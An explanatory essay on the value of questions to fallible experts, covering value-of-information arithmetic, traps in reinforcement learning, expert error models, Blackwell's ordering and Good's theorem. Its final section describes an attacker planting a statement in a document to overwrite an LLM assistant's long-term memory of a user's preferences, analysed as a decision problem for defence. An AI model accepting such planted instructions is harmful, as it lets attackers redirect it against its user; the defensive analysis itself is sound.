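# Asking a fallible expert and how errors in the answers lower the value of a question

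## The choice between asking, exploring and hedging, and the ways an expert can fail

In decision theory, an agent is anything that chooses between actions, such as a person, a firm, a robot or a program. Agents often have to choose before they know enough to choose well, and one thing they can do is ask an *expert*. The expert might be a doctor, a crowd worker who labels photographs, a human driver ready to take over an automated car, or another program. A *labeler* is an expert who answers by putting an example into a class ("this scan shows a tumor"), and a *mentor* is one who answers by showing or taking an action in the current situation. Real experts make mistakes, decline to answer and contradict themselves, and the value of a question depends on which of these they do and how often. The theory draws on decision analysis, which measures the value of information, on active learning,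 where a program picks which examples to have labeled, and on reinforcement learning, where a program learns from rewards how to act over time.

### Belief, payoff and the worth of an answer

An operator must decide whether to run a machine that is either sound or faulty. Running it earns 100 if it is sound and loses 200 if it is faulty, while leaving it off earns 0. The operator's *belief* is the probability she gives to each possibility, say 0.7 for sound and 0.3 for faulty. The *expected payoff* of an action is the average of its payoffs weighted by the belief. Running the machine has an expected payoff of 0.7 × 100 − 0.3 × 200 = 10. This is slightly more than she gets by leaving it off, so an operator who cares only about the average runs it.

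*Bayesian updating* is the rule for changing a belief in response to evidence. It multiplies the probability of each possibility by how likely the evidence would be if that possibility were true, then rescales the results so they add up to 1. People do this loosely when they see a wet pavement and conclude that it probably rained. Suppose a mechanic has *accuracy* q = 0.8, meaning that his answer, when he gives one, is right with probability 0.8 whatever the state of the machine. If he says the machine is faulty, "sound" gets 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.14 and "faulty" gets 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.24, so the probability that the machine is sound falls to 0.14/0.38, or about 0.37. The expected payoff of running it falls to roughly −89, so the operator leaves it off.

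An answer is valuable only because it can change the decision in this way. A weather forecast has no value to someone who carries an umbrella regardless. The *value of information* is the expected payoff with the answer minus the expected payoff without it. With a mechanic who never errs, the operator would run the machine in the 70% of cases where it is sound and leave it off otherwise, for an expected payoff of 70. Without him she expects 10, so his answer is worth 60. The answer is worth less if the mechanic is sometimes wrong, and nothing if he is unreliable enough. This value has to be weighed against the *query cost*, which is the cost of asking one question in the same units as the payoffs, such as the plumber's call-out fee or the morning lost waiting for him.

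Most decisions come in sequences, which are usually modeled as a *Markov decision process*, or MDP. An MDP consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a reward, and a rule that gives the probability of each next state from the current state and the chosen action. In a board game with dice, for example, what can happen next depends on where the piece is and what the player does, not on how the piece got there. A *policy* is a rule for choosing actions, and *regret* is the payoff an agent loses relative to a stated comparison policy. A commuter who spends twenty working days on the motorway, when a back road would have saved five minutes a day, has a regret of 100 minutes relative to the back road. Theorists usually hope for regret that grows more slowly than the number of steps T, because the average loss per step then shrinks toward zero and the agent can reasonably be said to have learned.

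A *trap* is a state from which the agent can never recover the lost value. For example, an agent that deletes the only copy of the family photographs enters a small trap. Once an agent enters a trap, its regret grows at least in proportion to time (Kosoy, 2019, *Delegative Reinforcement Learning*).

### Exploring, hedging, asking

*Exploring* means acting and watching the result. The operator runs the machine for an hour and listens, and accepts the risk of whatever goes wrong. Sunehag and Hutter (2012), in *Optimistic Agents are Asymptotically Optimal*, describe a general exploration strategy in which the agent acts as though the most favorable hypothesis it has not ruled out were true. If the reward it predicts fails to appear, the agent discards that hypothesis and adopts another. When the set of possible environments is finite, the agent eventually behaves optimally, at least from whatever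 situation it has reached by then.

*Hedging* means choosing an action that is acceptable under every possibility the agent still takes seriously. Leaving the machine off is a hedge because it earns zero whether the machine is sound or faulty. *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020) gives a precise version. Its pessimistic agent ranks its hypotheses by probability, takes them from the top until they cover more than a fixed share β of its belief, and picks the policy with the best worst case across those hypotheses. With β = 0.95, the operator must consider both "sound" and "faulty", so the worst case of running the machine is −200 and she leaves it off. With β = 0.6, "sound" alone covers enough and she runs it. Hedging at β = 0.95 gives up an expected 10 here. It can also lose more value over time, because an operator who never runs a sound machine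 never finds out that it is sound.

*Asking* avoids both of those problems, but it has a query cost and the expert may be wrong. An agent can easily combine the three responses. For example, Cohen and Hutter gave their agent a mentor because pessimism leaves it with little reason to try anything new.

### Heaven or Hell

When every mistake is recoverable, exploring can seem like the natural default, because the agent gives up only a little reward while it learns. This reasoning fails when there are traps, which are mistakes the agent can't recover from. Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, call the smallest example the "Heaven or Hell" problem. The agent has two actions, one leading to a state with high reward forever and the other to a state with low reward forever, and it can't tell in advance which is which.

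Suppose Heaven gives a reward of 1 per step and Hell gives 0, over T steps, with the first step's reward the same either way. Suppose also that there is a second world in which the two actions are swapped. The agent has seen nothing before its first choice, so it must pick action 1 with the same probability p in both worlds. Its expected regret is (1 − p)(T − 1) in the world where action 1 leads to Heaven, and p(T − 1) in the other. These sum to T − 1, so in at least one world its expected regret is at least (T − 1)/2, half the reward available after the first step, however long it lives and however well it chooses from the second step on. Kosoy uses a similar pair of environments for the same purpose. If the problem also offered a hedge, such as staying at the fork, the agent could use it to avoid Hell but would never reach Heaven.

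One question to a perfect mentor tells the agent which action is right, but asking a fallible mentor only reduces the expected regret. If the mentor names the right action with probability q and the agent follows the advice, its expected regret relative to the best policy is (1 − q)(T − 1) in both worlds, which still grows in proportion to T. With a 1% error rate, the agent loses an expected 1% of all future reward. Plaut and colleagues measure regret against the mentor instead, so an agent that follows a mistaken mentor into Hell has no regret by their measure. When the mentor is fallible, it therefore matters whether a guarantee compares the agent with the mentor or with the best policy.

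Much of learning theory avoids the problem of irreversible mistakes by assuming that the agent can always get back to where it was, or that something resets it periodically. Other work counts regret only from the agent's present position, so an agent stuck where all actions are equally useless scores as optimal. *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (Cohen, Catt and Hutter, 2020) examines this last standard. An agent that is certain to approach optimal behavior in every computable environment has to keep trying everything, infinitely often. The paper proves that, for any event, such an agent will with probability 1 either see the event happen or reach a point after which it can no longer bring it about. If the event is the agent's own destruction, the agent ends up destroyed or incapacitated. The proof assumes that no course of action yields near-maximal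 reward forever, and it concerns an unlimited future and an agent that cannot rule out any computable environment in advance. It therefore doesn't apply to an agent with good prior knowledge of the hazards. *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) suggests getting that knowledge from a supervisor, such as a doctor who watches over an AI doctor.

### How experts go wrong

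We learn little about an expert from an error rate alone. Two mechanics who are each wrong 20% of the time can need opposite treatment, depending on when they are wrong. Diochnos (2026), in *Fundamentals for Binary Classification Under Label Noise*, sorts models of labeling error by what the chance of a wrong label may depend on: nothing, the example, its true class, or somebody's choice. This classification is a useful starting point for describing the failings of experts generally, though it needs a few additions.

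**Errors independent of the question.** The expert gives the wrong answer with the same probability η < 1/2 on every question, a model known as random classification noise. An inspector who judges every part correctly but ticks the wrong box one time in twenty roughly fits this model. His error rate is the same on easy and hard parts, and if he gets a part wrong and is given it again, he will most likely get it right.

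**Errors can grow near the boundary.** The error rate η(x) depends on the question x and rises toward 1/2 as x approaches the line between two classes. This pattern is well documented among pathologists reading breast biopsies. Andrew Beck, a Harvard pathologist writing in *Progress in Medicine* (2015), highlighted a study by Joann Elmore and colleagues that found 96% diagnostic agreement on invasive cancer but only 48% on benign lesions with atypia, meaning cells that look abnormal without being cancerous. Sorting some checked answers by difficulty can show whether an expert fails in this way, because the mistakes will be concentrated among the hardest questions.

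**Abstention.** The expert may reply "no answer", with a probability that can depend on x. In *Active Learning from Imperfect Labelers*, Yan, Chaudhuri and Javidi (2016) show that these refusals can hinder or help learning. Suppose examples lie on a line from 0 to 1, the boundary between two labels is at 0.3, and the expert abstains with probability 1 − √|x − 0.3|. She then declines 50% of the time at 0.55, 80% at 0.34, and always at 0.3, so the agent can locate the boundary by finding where refusals become more frequent. If she instead declines 68% of the time everywhere between 0.2 and 0.4, as she might if she were just busy, refusals in that range carry no information about where the boundary lies. The agent can distinguish the two cases without knowing any right answers, by checking whether the refusal rate changes across the range.

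**Persistent errors.** The expert's first answer to a question x is wrong with probability p < 1/2, and every repeat of the question returns the same answer, so asking again gives no new information. *Clustering with Noisy Queries* (2017) assumes this in its model of crowd workers who judge whether two records describe the same thing, and *Towards a Query-Optimal and Time-Efficient Algorithm for Clustering with a Faulty Oracle* (2021) uses the usual name, persistent noise.

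Asking an expert the same question twice can reveal errors that vary but not errors that persist, because an expert who repeats an answer may be either persistently wrong or right. For *Diagnostic Reproducibility* (2017), pathologists from eight US states read 60 breast specimens twice, at least nine months apart. *Photon Absorption Remote Sensing Imaging of Breast Needle Core Biopsies* cites self-agreement rates for this kind of re-reading of 92% for invasive cancer and 53% for atypia. This suggests that in borderline cases such as atypia, a second reading can catch much of a pathologist's error.

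**Shared errors.** If two experts with error rates p₁ and p₂ made independent errors, both would be wrong on a fraction p₁p₂ of questions. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (Gorbett, Shaham and Jana, 2026) gives the general rate at which two models both accept a false claim as p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂)), where ρ is the correlation between their errors. With error rates of 10% and 5%, both are wrong 0.5% of the time if their errors are independent, and 5% of the time in the worst case.

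Experts can share errors because they rely on the same source. *Query K-means Clustering and the Double Dixie Cup Problem* (2018) mentions crowd workers who all answer from the first search result, which makes their errors both persistent and shared. Language models also share errors, though the reasons are harder to see. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of fifteen models scored 84.3%, below the 90.5% of the best single model, although at least one model had the right answer on 98.4% of the questions. Choosing better experts does not solve the problem, since *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that errors were more correlated among the more accurate models. Shared error can be detected by comparing two experts on questions with known answers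 and counting how often both are wrong. Their agreement on questions with unknown answers does not show whether they share errors.

An expert has a **systematic bias** when its error rate depends on the true answer. The false alarm rate η₋ then differs from the miss rate η₊, so mistakes lean in one direction. In one pair of claims that Gorbett and colleagues gave to language models, the first claim is that 61 is less than 72 and the second is that it is greater. A model biased toward yes accepts both. Asking a question and its opposite reveals this bias without an answer key. However, a model that rejects the true claim and accepts the false one also passes this test, as do two models that make this mistake together.

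An unbiased expert will still produce more false alarms than misses if harmless cases far outnumber the others. According to The ASCO Post's *Some Diagnostic Variability in Interpreting Breast Biopsy Slides*, a panel's consensus diagnosis would show 53.6% of atypia diagnoses to be too severe and 8.6% to be too mild. That gap may reflect a bias toward severe diagnoses, but it could also reflect a large share of harmless slides. Checking for bias requires comparing the error rate among slides that are harmless with the error rate among slides that are not.

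Under **deliberate deception**, there is some probability η that the expert gets to choose the answer freely, in light of everything said so far. Diochnos calls the labeling version malicious classification noise. For example, a mechanic who earns a commission on repairs may call a sound machine faulty when he expects nobody to check. A deceiver can imitate the other failings. One who lies at every chance looks exactly like the inspector with the wrong box, so the pattern of answers can't rule out deception. Better evidence is whether the expert's mistakes serve his interests, and whether he does worse on questions he believes the agent can't verify than on surprise checks.

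The amount of lying a learner can tolerate also depends heavily on what the liar controls. If he controls only the labels, a learner with enough examples can tolerate any rate of lying below one half. If he can replace the examples too, the limit is much lower. Diochnos gives a proof of a theorem by Kearns and Li in which two candidate rules differ only on one rare case, and the liar shows that case with the wrong label just often enough to cancel out the honest examples of it. No learner can then guarantee an error below ε once he tampers with a fraction ε/(1 + ε) of the examples. For a target of 5% error, that is about 4.8%.

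A mentor can be safe but far from optimal. Kosoy calls a mentor ε-sane if the mentor never takes an action that leads into a trap and, in every state, takes the best long-term action with probability above ε. The second condition is weak. If every lever on a row of slot machines is safe, a mentor who pulls levers at random is ε-sane as long as ε is less than one over the number of levers. The evidence for this failing is a long record with no irreparable losses but steadily worse results than some other action that also turns out to be safe. Such a mentor may still be a poor judge of other people's plans. Cohen and Hutter warn that a mentor might not recognize a dangerous sequence of actions even if he would never have taken it himself.

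### What to settle first

Experts combine these failings, and their answers alone may not reveal the mixture. *Behavior Cloning is Not All You Need* (2026) makes this point about mentors who act under noise. Without assumptions about how the noise corrupts their actions, it can be impossible to recover what they meant to do. A mentor who turns left 60% of the time at a junction may intend left and often slip, or intend right and tend to drift left. Most of the tests above use outside information, such as a known answer, a second expert or a look at the consequences. Whatever those tests leave unsettled has to be worked out from knowledge of how the expert works.

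Describing the expert therefore comes first, because different errors need different remedies. Repeating a question corrects the inspector's slips but not a persistent error. In *When (and How) to Trust the Expert*, Berthelot, Preux and Akrour (2026) found that the choice of method also depends on the expert in reinforcement learning. They compared methods that let a learning program query an existing controller, and they degraded the controllers by tuning them badly, biasing their actions and adding noise to their observations. No method was best in every case, and each failed under its own predictable conditions. Their rule for choosing a method uses facts available before training: the expert's quality, how the task terminates and the type of degradation.

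The next step, before measuring the mechanic's accuracy, is to estimate what a perfect answer would be worth, because a fallible answer can't be worth more than that. If the mechanic charges 70 and a perfect answer is worth 60, there is no need to measure his accuracy. If he charges 15, his accuracy matters and should be measured. If it is too low, the operator can consider raising it by repeating the question or adding a second mechanic, provided the improvement is worth more than it costs. She can then decide whether to ask.

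## Working out what a noisy answer is worth

The mechanic in the machine example charges 15 for an opinion that would be worth 60 if he never erred. Simple arithmetic gives the accuracy he needs to be worth his fee. To keep the numbers small, we now count in units of ten, so running the machine earns 10 if it is sound and loses 20 if it is faulty, and the mechanic charges 1.5. The operator is 70% sure the machine is sound, so without the mechanic's opinion the operator runs it and expects to earn 1.

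### One answer, one decision

Suppose she asks the mechanic and does what he says. She then runs the machine in two cases. With probability 0.7q, it is sound and he says so, and she earns 10. With probability 0.3(1 − q), it is faulty and he misses the fault, and she loses 20. Her expected payoff is 7q − 6(1 − q), or 13q − 6. Subtracting the 1 she expects without asking gives the value of his answer, 13q − 7. That is 6 if he is always right, 4.7 at an accuracy of 0.9, and 0.8 at 0.6.

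*Informational Substitutes* (Chen and Waggoner, 2017) gives the general form for calculating the value of a noisy answer. It is the average payoff of the best action after each possible answer, weighted by the probability of that answer, minus the payoff of the best action chosen without asking.

The formula 13q − 7 reaches zero at q = 7/13, about 0.54, so a mechanic who is only slightly better than a coin is useless to her. Running the machine pays on average only if the probability that it is sound exceeds 2/3. Soloviev and Halpern (2020), in *Information Acquisition Under Resource Limitations in a Noisy Environment*, derive this kind of cut-off for any agent that can act or abstain. To act, the agent needs a confidence greater than the loss from being wrong divided by the sum of the loss and the gain, here 20/30. The operator starts at 0.7, just above the cut-off. If a mechanic with accuracy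 0.52 says "faulty", her belief drops to 0.68 and she still runs the machine. She would also run it if he said "sound", so his answer cannot change her decision.

Answers can also be useful when their accuracy is below one half, because the operator can do the opposite of what the mechanic says. If he is right only 10% of the time, reversing his answers gives her an expected payoff of 13(1 − q) − 6 = 5.7, the same as obeying a mechanic who is right 90% of the time. A driver who knows that her fuel gauge is wired backwards can use it in the same way. Answers are worthless only when q lies between 6/13 and 7/13, where neither obeying nor reversing them beats ignoring them. All of this depends on the operator knowing that the mechanic is usually wrong. If she takes him for an ordinary mechanic and obeys him, her expected loss is 4.7.

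A query cost raises the accuracy the expert needs. If the question costs 1, the answer has to be worth more than 1, which requires an accuracy above 8/13 (about 0.62), or below 5/13 for a contrarian. At the mechanic's actual price of 1.5, the required accuracy is 0.65.

The same mechanic's answer can be valuable to one operator and useless to another who faces identical payoffs. At an accuracy of 0.8, his answer is worth 3.4 to the operator who is initially 70% sure that the machine is sound. Her colleague, who is already 90% sure, expects 7 from running the machine and only 6.8 from following his advice, so she ignores him. If an operator's initial probability s that the machine is sound is above 2/3, the mechanic's answer can change her decision only if his accuracy exceeds s/(2 − s), which is about 0.82 at s = 0.9.

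### Trying the machine instead

So far the operator has decided only once. Now suppose that the machine stays in the same state for ten rounds and that running it once reveals that state. If a fault does no damage beyond a loss of 20, she can just try the machine. With probability 0.7 she earns 10 in each of the ten rounds, and with probability 0.3 she loses 20 and leaves it off from then on. Exploring therefore has an expected value of 70 − 6 = 64.

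A perfect answer would bring 70, so it is still worth 6. But as accuracy falls, the answer becomes worthless much sooner than before. If she obeys the mechanic, she expects 70q − 6(1 − q) = 76q − 6, which exceeds 64 only when q is above 70/76, or about 0.921. False alarms hurt her most now, because leaving a sound machine off gives up 100, while trying a faulty one loses 20. A trial is therefore worthwhile whenever the probability that the machine is sound exceeds 1/6. If a mechanic with accuracy 0.9 says "faulty", that probability falls only to 0.21, so she tries the machine anyway.

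The result is very different if a fault costs 200 and ends the run. Exploring then yields 70 − 60 = 10. A trial still reveals the state, but too late to be useful. Obeying the mechanic yields 130q − 60, which beats 10 when q exceeds 7/13. This is the same threshold as in the single decision, though the stakes are ten times as large.

| Accuracy of the expert | Value: one decision | Value: ten rounds, a fault costs 20 once | Value: ten rounds, a fault costs 200 and ends the run |
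|---|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | 6 | 6 | 60 |
| 0.95 | 5.35 | 2.2 | 53.5 |
| 0.90 | 4.7 | 0 | 47 |
| 0.80 | 3.4 | 0 | 34 |
| 0.60 | 0.8 | 0 | 8 |
| 0.50 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

An agent that can learn from its own mistakes without much harm gains from asking an expert only if the expert is very good, but an agent facing a trap can benefit from asking even a mediocre one.

### An operator who wants to be nearly certain

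The operator in these calculations cares only about the average. Cohen and Hutter's pessimistic agent with β = 0.95 runs the machine only if it assigns more than 95% probability to "sound". If a mechanic with accuracy 0.9 says "sound" once, that probability rises from 70% to 95.5%, and the agent runs the machine. If the mechanic's accuracy is 0.85, the probability rises to only 93%, and the agent leaves the machine off. It then needs a second "sound" with independent errors, which raises the probability to 98.7%. A single "sound" is enough only if the mechanic's accuracy is above about 0.891.

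This makes the value of an answer jump instead of rising smoothly as accuracy increases. At an accuracy of 0.85, the agent never runs the machine after only one answer, so that answer is worth nothing to it, but it is worth 4.05 to an operator who cares about the average. At 0.9, one answer is worth 5.7 to the agent and 4.7 to the operator. It is worth more to the agent because the agent would have earned nothing without it. With two answers at 0.85, the agent earns 4.92 on average before query costs. It needs the second answer only if the first is "sound", so it asks 1.64 questions on average.

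A high confidence threshold can also determine which question to ask. Soloviev and Halpern give an example with two unrelated statements, each true with probability 1/2. An agent can guess that at least one is true, winning 1 if right and losing 16 if wrong, or decline to guess. It can first run two tests, each right 75% of the time. Guessing is worthwhile only if the agent is more than 94.1% sure. One favorable test on each statement leaves it 93.75% sure, which is not enough, but two favorable tests on the same statement leave it 95% sure. Soloviev and Halpern conclude that the best strategy is to pick either statement and ignore the other, even though both matter equally to the guess.

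### Ranking experts when the decision is unknown

Each of these values applies to a particular decision. A firm hiring a mechanic for a hundred different machines would like to know whether one candidate is better than another whatever the stakes. The statistician David Blackwell gave the standard answer in *Comparison of Experiments* (1951). He describes a source of information, which he calls an experiment, by the probability of each result in each state of the world. Building on work by Bohnenblust, Shapley and Sherman, he calls one experiment more informative than another if, in every decision problem, a person using the first can achieve any expected losses, state by state, that she could achieve using the second.

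*Notes on Blackwell Dominance* (Börgers, 2023) describes an equivalent test that avoids checking every possible decision. It represents each experiment as a table with a row for each state and a column for each result. Experiment P is more informative than experiment Q exactly when some table M satisfies PM = Q, where M gives the probability of turning each result of P into each result of Q. M must be the same in every state, so Q is a *garbling* of P, a version with added noise that doesn't depend on the true state.

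Suppose a mechanic with accuracy 0.9 reports through a clerk who reverses one message in eight. The messages that arrive are right with probability 0.9 × 7/8 + 0.1 × 1/8 = 0.8. Anyone who employs this mechanic could hire such a clerk to imitate a mechanic with accuracy 0.8, so the more accurate mechanic is worth at least as much in every decision. A clerk who reverses every message turns accuracy 0.9 into 0.1, and a second such clerk turns it back, so mechanics with accuracies 0.9 and 0.1 are equally informative. Experts who each have a single error rate can always be ranked by how far their accuracy is from one half.

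The order no longer ranks every pair of experts when false alarms and misses have different rates. For two states, Blackwell's *Equivalent Comparisons of Experiments* (1953) showed that the comparison depends only on those two rates. Suppose one mechanic never misses a fault but condemns 20% of sound machines, while another never condemns a sound machine but misses 20% of faults. In the single decision, the first mechanic's answer is worth 4.6 and the second's is worth 4.8. If a fault cost 40 instead of 20, the first would be worth 5.6 and the second 4.6. Neither answer is a garbling of the other, and which mechanic to hire depends on what a fault costs. *Blackwell without Priors* (2025) offers a secondary ranking of pairs like this for decision makers with no prior belief, and it agrees with Blackwell's wherever his applies. An operator who knows her payoffs and both error rates doesn't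 need it, since she can calculate the two values directly.

### Whether a free answer can hurt

In the machine example, an answer never has a negative value before query cost, whatever its accuracy, and this holds generally. The statistician I. J. Good proved in 1967 that an agent who maximizes expected payoff and updates its beliefs by Bayes' rule never expects to lose by looking at free evidence before it acts. He was replying to the philosopher A. J. Ayer, who had asked why anyone should prefer a probability based on more evidence to one based on less. Torsell (2024), in *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence*, traces the idea further back, to an unpublished note by Frank Ramsey, a 1931 paper by the Polish logician Janina Hosiasson and a 1954 proof by Leonard Savage.

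The machine example shows how the proof works. Suppose a mechanic has accuracy 0.9, and split the expected payoff of running the machine according to what he would say. The cases in which he says "sound" contribute 0.63 × 10 − 0.03 × 20 = 5.7, and those in which he says "faulty" contribute 0.07 × 10 − 0.27 × 20 = −4.7. An operator who runs the machine without asking gets both parts, which add up to 1. If she asks, she can choose separately in each part, so she keeps the 5.7 and replaces the −4.7 with 0. Choosing the best action in each part can never yield less than choosing one action for all of them. As Torsell notes, it yields strictly more unless the same actions are best whatever the answer.

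This holds even if the expert isn't any good. In *Don't Look Now*, Ahmed and Salow use the example of a free tip on whether a horse called Red Rum will win. The bettor may think little of the tipster, but she needs some estimate of how likely a win is given each forecast. If neither forecast would change her bet, she loses nothing by listening.

The theorem guarantees only that she will do at least as well on average. If the mechanic is right 90% of the time, there is a 7% chance that he condemns a sound machine and costs her 10, and a 27% chance that he catches a fault and saves her 20. The expected saving of 5.4 minus the expected loss of 0.7 gives the same 4.7 as before.

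The theorem also has premises that a real consultation can violate. Asking must be free in every sense, requiring no money or time and no lost opportunities. It must not change the thing the operator is asking about, so the theorem doesn't cover a mechanic who might damage the machine while inspecting it. The operator must also be right about how the answers relate to the truth. If she obeys a mechanic she wrongly believes to be accurate, she can end up with less than the 1 she started with.

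Ahmed and Salow argue that the theorem can fail even when looking is free and harmless. Suppose a clock has one hand, sixty possible positions and no markings, and a person can read it only to within one position. If the hand points at 52, her evidence is that it points at 51, 52 or 53. Two of those three are odd, so she becomes 67% confident that the position is odd, though 52 is even. Wherever the hand points, she favors the wrong answer in this way. If someone offers her bets on "odd" and "even" that each cost 60 cents and pay a dollar if they win, she declines both without looking, but after looking she always buys the losing one.

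The obvious reply is that if 52 is the only position that produces this evidence, she could work backwards and conclude that the hand points at 52. Ahmed and Salow answer that with vision this imprecise, she can't tell exactly which evidence she has. Epistemologists still disagree about whether that is possible. The dispute matters little for most questions to experts, because an operator who hears "faulty" knows that she heard "faulty" and not "sound".

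Hedging can also cause a more practical problem by leading an agent to refuse a free answer. Before the 95% pessimistic agent has heard anything, it still takes both "sound" and "faulty" seriously. Suppose it considers asking a mechanic with accuracy 0.9 and running the machine if he says "sound". In the worst case the machine is faulty, he misses the fault one time in ten, and the plan loses an average of 2. Leaving the machine off loses nothing, so by its own standard the agent should refuse the free answer, even though it would run the machine after hearing "sound". In *Can free evidence be bad?* (2016), Bradley and Steele prove a related result, that Good's theorem fails under the plausible decision theories for agents with imprecise beliefs, such as those that hold a range of probabilities instead of a single one.

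The agent no longer refuses if it can commit beforehand to a plan for each answer, because "leave it off whatever he says" is one of the available plans. The answer then neither harms nor helps this agent. A designer who wants a cautious agent to consult experts therefore has to give it a reason to ask that doesn't come from its worst-case reasoning.

### Why slightly informative answers can be worth nothing

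The dead zone between 6/13 and 7/13 is an instance of a theorem that Roy Radner and Joseph Stiglitz published in 1984. They showed that, under certain conditions, the first small amount of information an agent acquires has no marginal value. If more information does eventually help, its value must at some point grow faster than its quantity. By contrast, economists usually expect the first units of a good to be the most useful.

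Chade and Schlee (2001), in *Another Look at the Radner-Stiglitz Nonconcavity in the Value of Information*, set out the conditions. Let θ measure the quality of the information, with θ = 0 meaning none. The original theorem assumes finitely many states and signals and requires two further things:

- The probability of each signal in each state changes smoothly with θ at θ = 0.
- Some best way of responding to the signals changes continuously as θ rises from zero, and at θ = 0 it prescribes the same action for every signal.

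The machine example satisfies both. With θ = 2q − 1, the value of the mechanic's answer is zero until θ reaches 1/13 and then rises in a straight line to 6.

Each condition excludes cases in which a little information is worth something. The second condition fails if the operator starts exactly at the break-even belief of 2/3. Running the machine and leaving it off are then equally good, so even slight evidence can decide which she chooses. An answer from a mechanic with accuracy q is worth (20/3)(2q − 1), which is about 0.13 even when q is only 0.51.

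It can also fail when the signal is rare but decisive. Chade and Schlee describe a signal that occurs in only one state, and then only with a small probability. In the machine example, the equivalent is a mechanic who finds a proportion θ of all faults and never raises a false alarm. When he says "faulty", her probability that the machine is sound drops from 0.7 to 0, however small θ is. His answer is worth 6θ. The answer of a mechanic who catches one fault in a hundred is therefore worth 0.06, while the answer of one who is right 53% of the time is worth nothing.

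The smoothness condition stops quality from rising too quickly at the start. To see why this matters, suppose someone must state the probability that a machine is sound and is penalized by the squared error. If she starts with a belief of one half, her expected penalty is 0.25, and an answer of accuracy q reduces it by (q − 1/2)². When q − 1/2 grows in proportion to what she spends on the expert, the benefit grows with the square of her spending, so the first penny brings almost no benefit. But if q − 1/2 grows with the square root of her spending, the benefit is proportional to her spending, and the first penny is as useful as any other.

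These conditions depend on the operator's beliefs and payoffs as well as on the expert. De Lara and Gilotte (2007), in *A tight sufficient condition for Radner-Stiglitz nonconcavity in the value of information*, found a condition on the information alone that makes the first small amount of it worthless to every decision maker. If that condition fails, the first small amount has some value under at least one set of payoffs.

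How common these increasing returns are depends on how the amount of information is measured. Whitmeyer (2024), in *Call the Dentist! A (Con-)Cavity in the Value of Information*, measures it by how far the agent's beliefs are expected to move, and lets the agent choose the most useful signal of a given size. The first unit then always has a positive value, and later units never add more than earlier ones. An agent limited to a small amount of information can choose a small chance of a decisive answer over a guaranteed vague one. If an adversary instead picks the least useful signal of the same size, the first unit is worthless for almost every starting belief. Chade and Schlee think increasing returns are difficult to rule out in any fairly general model, even when the amount is measured by the number of independent observations. They give an example in which each further observation is worth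 more than the last.

Whitmeyer's result implies that the form of an expert's answer matters as much as the error rate to someone hiring the expert. A brief inspection can be worth paying for if it turns up an occasional obvious fault, but may be a waste of money if it yields a vague impression of every machine. Radner and Stiglitz concluded that people won't buy information in small quantities, and that their demand will jump from nothing to a sizable amount as the price falls.

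An answer that is worthless alone may still be useful alongside another. Shah, Mandal and Azhar (2026), in *All Substitution Is Local*, prove that if no answer from one source can change the decision, consulting it can never lower the expected value of a second source and may raise it. Suppose two mechanics each have accuracy 0.53 and make independent errors. Neither answer alone would change the operator's decision. But if both say "faulty", her belief falls to 0.65, just under the break-even point, and she leaves the machine off. The pair is worth about 0.14. An operator who rejects every source that is not worth consulting alone can therefore miss a useful combination.

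### Query cost plus error rate

When all wrong decisions are equally bad, the calculation reduces to one inequality. Hossain, Shayoni and Morol (2026), in *CAPTURE*, prove it for a language-model assistant that keeps a long-term memory of its user. The assistant finds a statement that contradicts its records, for example that the user now wants short summaries without code. Either the user has changed her mind or an attacker has planted the statement in a document. The assistant can accept the statement, reject it or ask her.

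Let a wrong decision cost 1, and let ζ be the assistant's probability that an attacker wrote the statement. Accepting it has an expected cost of ζ and rejecting it has an expected cost of 1 − ζ. The best unaided decision therefore costs e, the smaller of the two. Asking costs κ, and the answer is wrong with probability ε whether the statement is genuine or planted. An assistant that asks and obeys goes wrong with probability ζε + (1 − ζ)ε. This equals ε, so its belief drops out. Asking pays exactly when

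κ + ε < e,

that is, when the query cost plus the expert's error rate is below the error rate of deciding unaided. With κ = 0.05 and ε = 0.1, the assistant should ask whenever ζ is between 0.15 and 0.85. The theorem also covers an assistant that has to choose between always asking and never asking: it should always ask if κ + ε is below its average unaided error.

Hossain and colleagues derive the rule for assistants that obey the answer. Under their assumptions, an assistant that combined the answer with its own belief could not do better, although they allow that it might. An assistant that hears a yes or a no has four policies: obey, do the opposite, always accept or always reject, with error rates of ε, 1 − ε, ζ and 1 − ζ respectively. Since ε is below one half, the lowest of these is either ε or e, the smaller of ζ and 1 − ζ.

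The assumption of equal costs matters more. In the machine example, the operator who runs the machine unaided is wrong 30% of the time. Under the rule, she would ignore any mechanic with an error rate above 0.3, yet a mechanic with an error rate of 0.4 is worth 0.8 to her. He makes more mistakes than she does, but many of his are false alarms, which cost 10, while all of hers come from running a faulty machine, which costs 20. Counting losses instead of errors fixes the rule. Compared with a perfect decision, she loses an average of 6 unaided and 13(1 − q) if she obeys the mechanic. Asking is worthwhile when the query cost plus 13(1 − q) is below 6, so with a query cost of 1, q must again exceed 8/13.

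The theorem also requires the error rate to be the same for genuine and planted statements, a symmetry the paper calls "required and not cosmetic". Suppose a user who tends to say yes wrongly disowns 4% of her genuine changes of mind but confirms 36% of the planted statements. Her error rate is 20% if the two are equally common. If the assistant is 75% sure that a statement is planted, its unaided error is 0.25, and under the rule with ε = 0.2 it should ask as long as the question costs less than 0.05. But if it always followed her answer, its error would rise to 0.28. Even after a yes, it should still think the statement more likely planted than not, so the question is worthless because neither answer can change its decision. If the assistant is instead 25% sure that the statement is planted, its unaided error is still 0.25, but following her answer cuts it to 0.12. A single error rate therefore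 can't show whether a biased expert is worth asking, because that also depends on which answer the assistant already thinks more likely. Soloviev and Halpern also assume equal rates of false positives and false negatives, but they say they do so to keep the notation simple and could easily relax the assumption.

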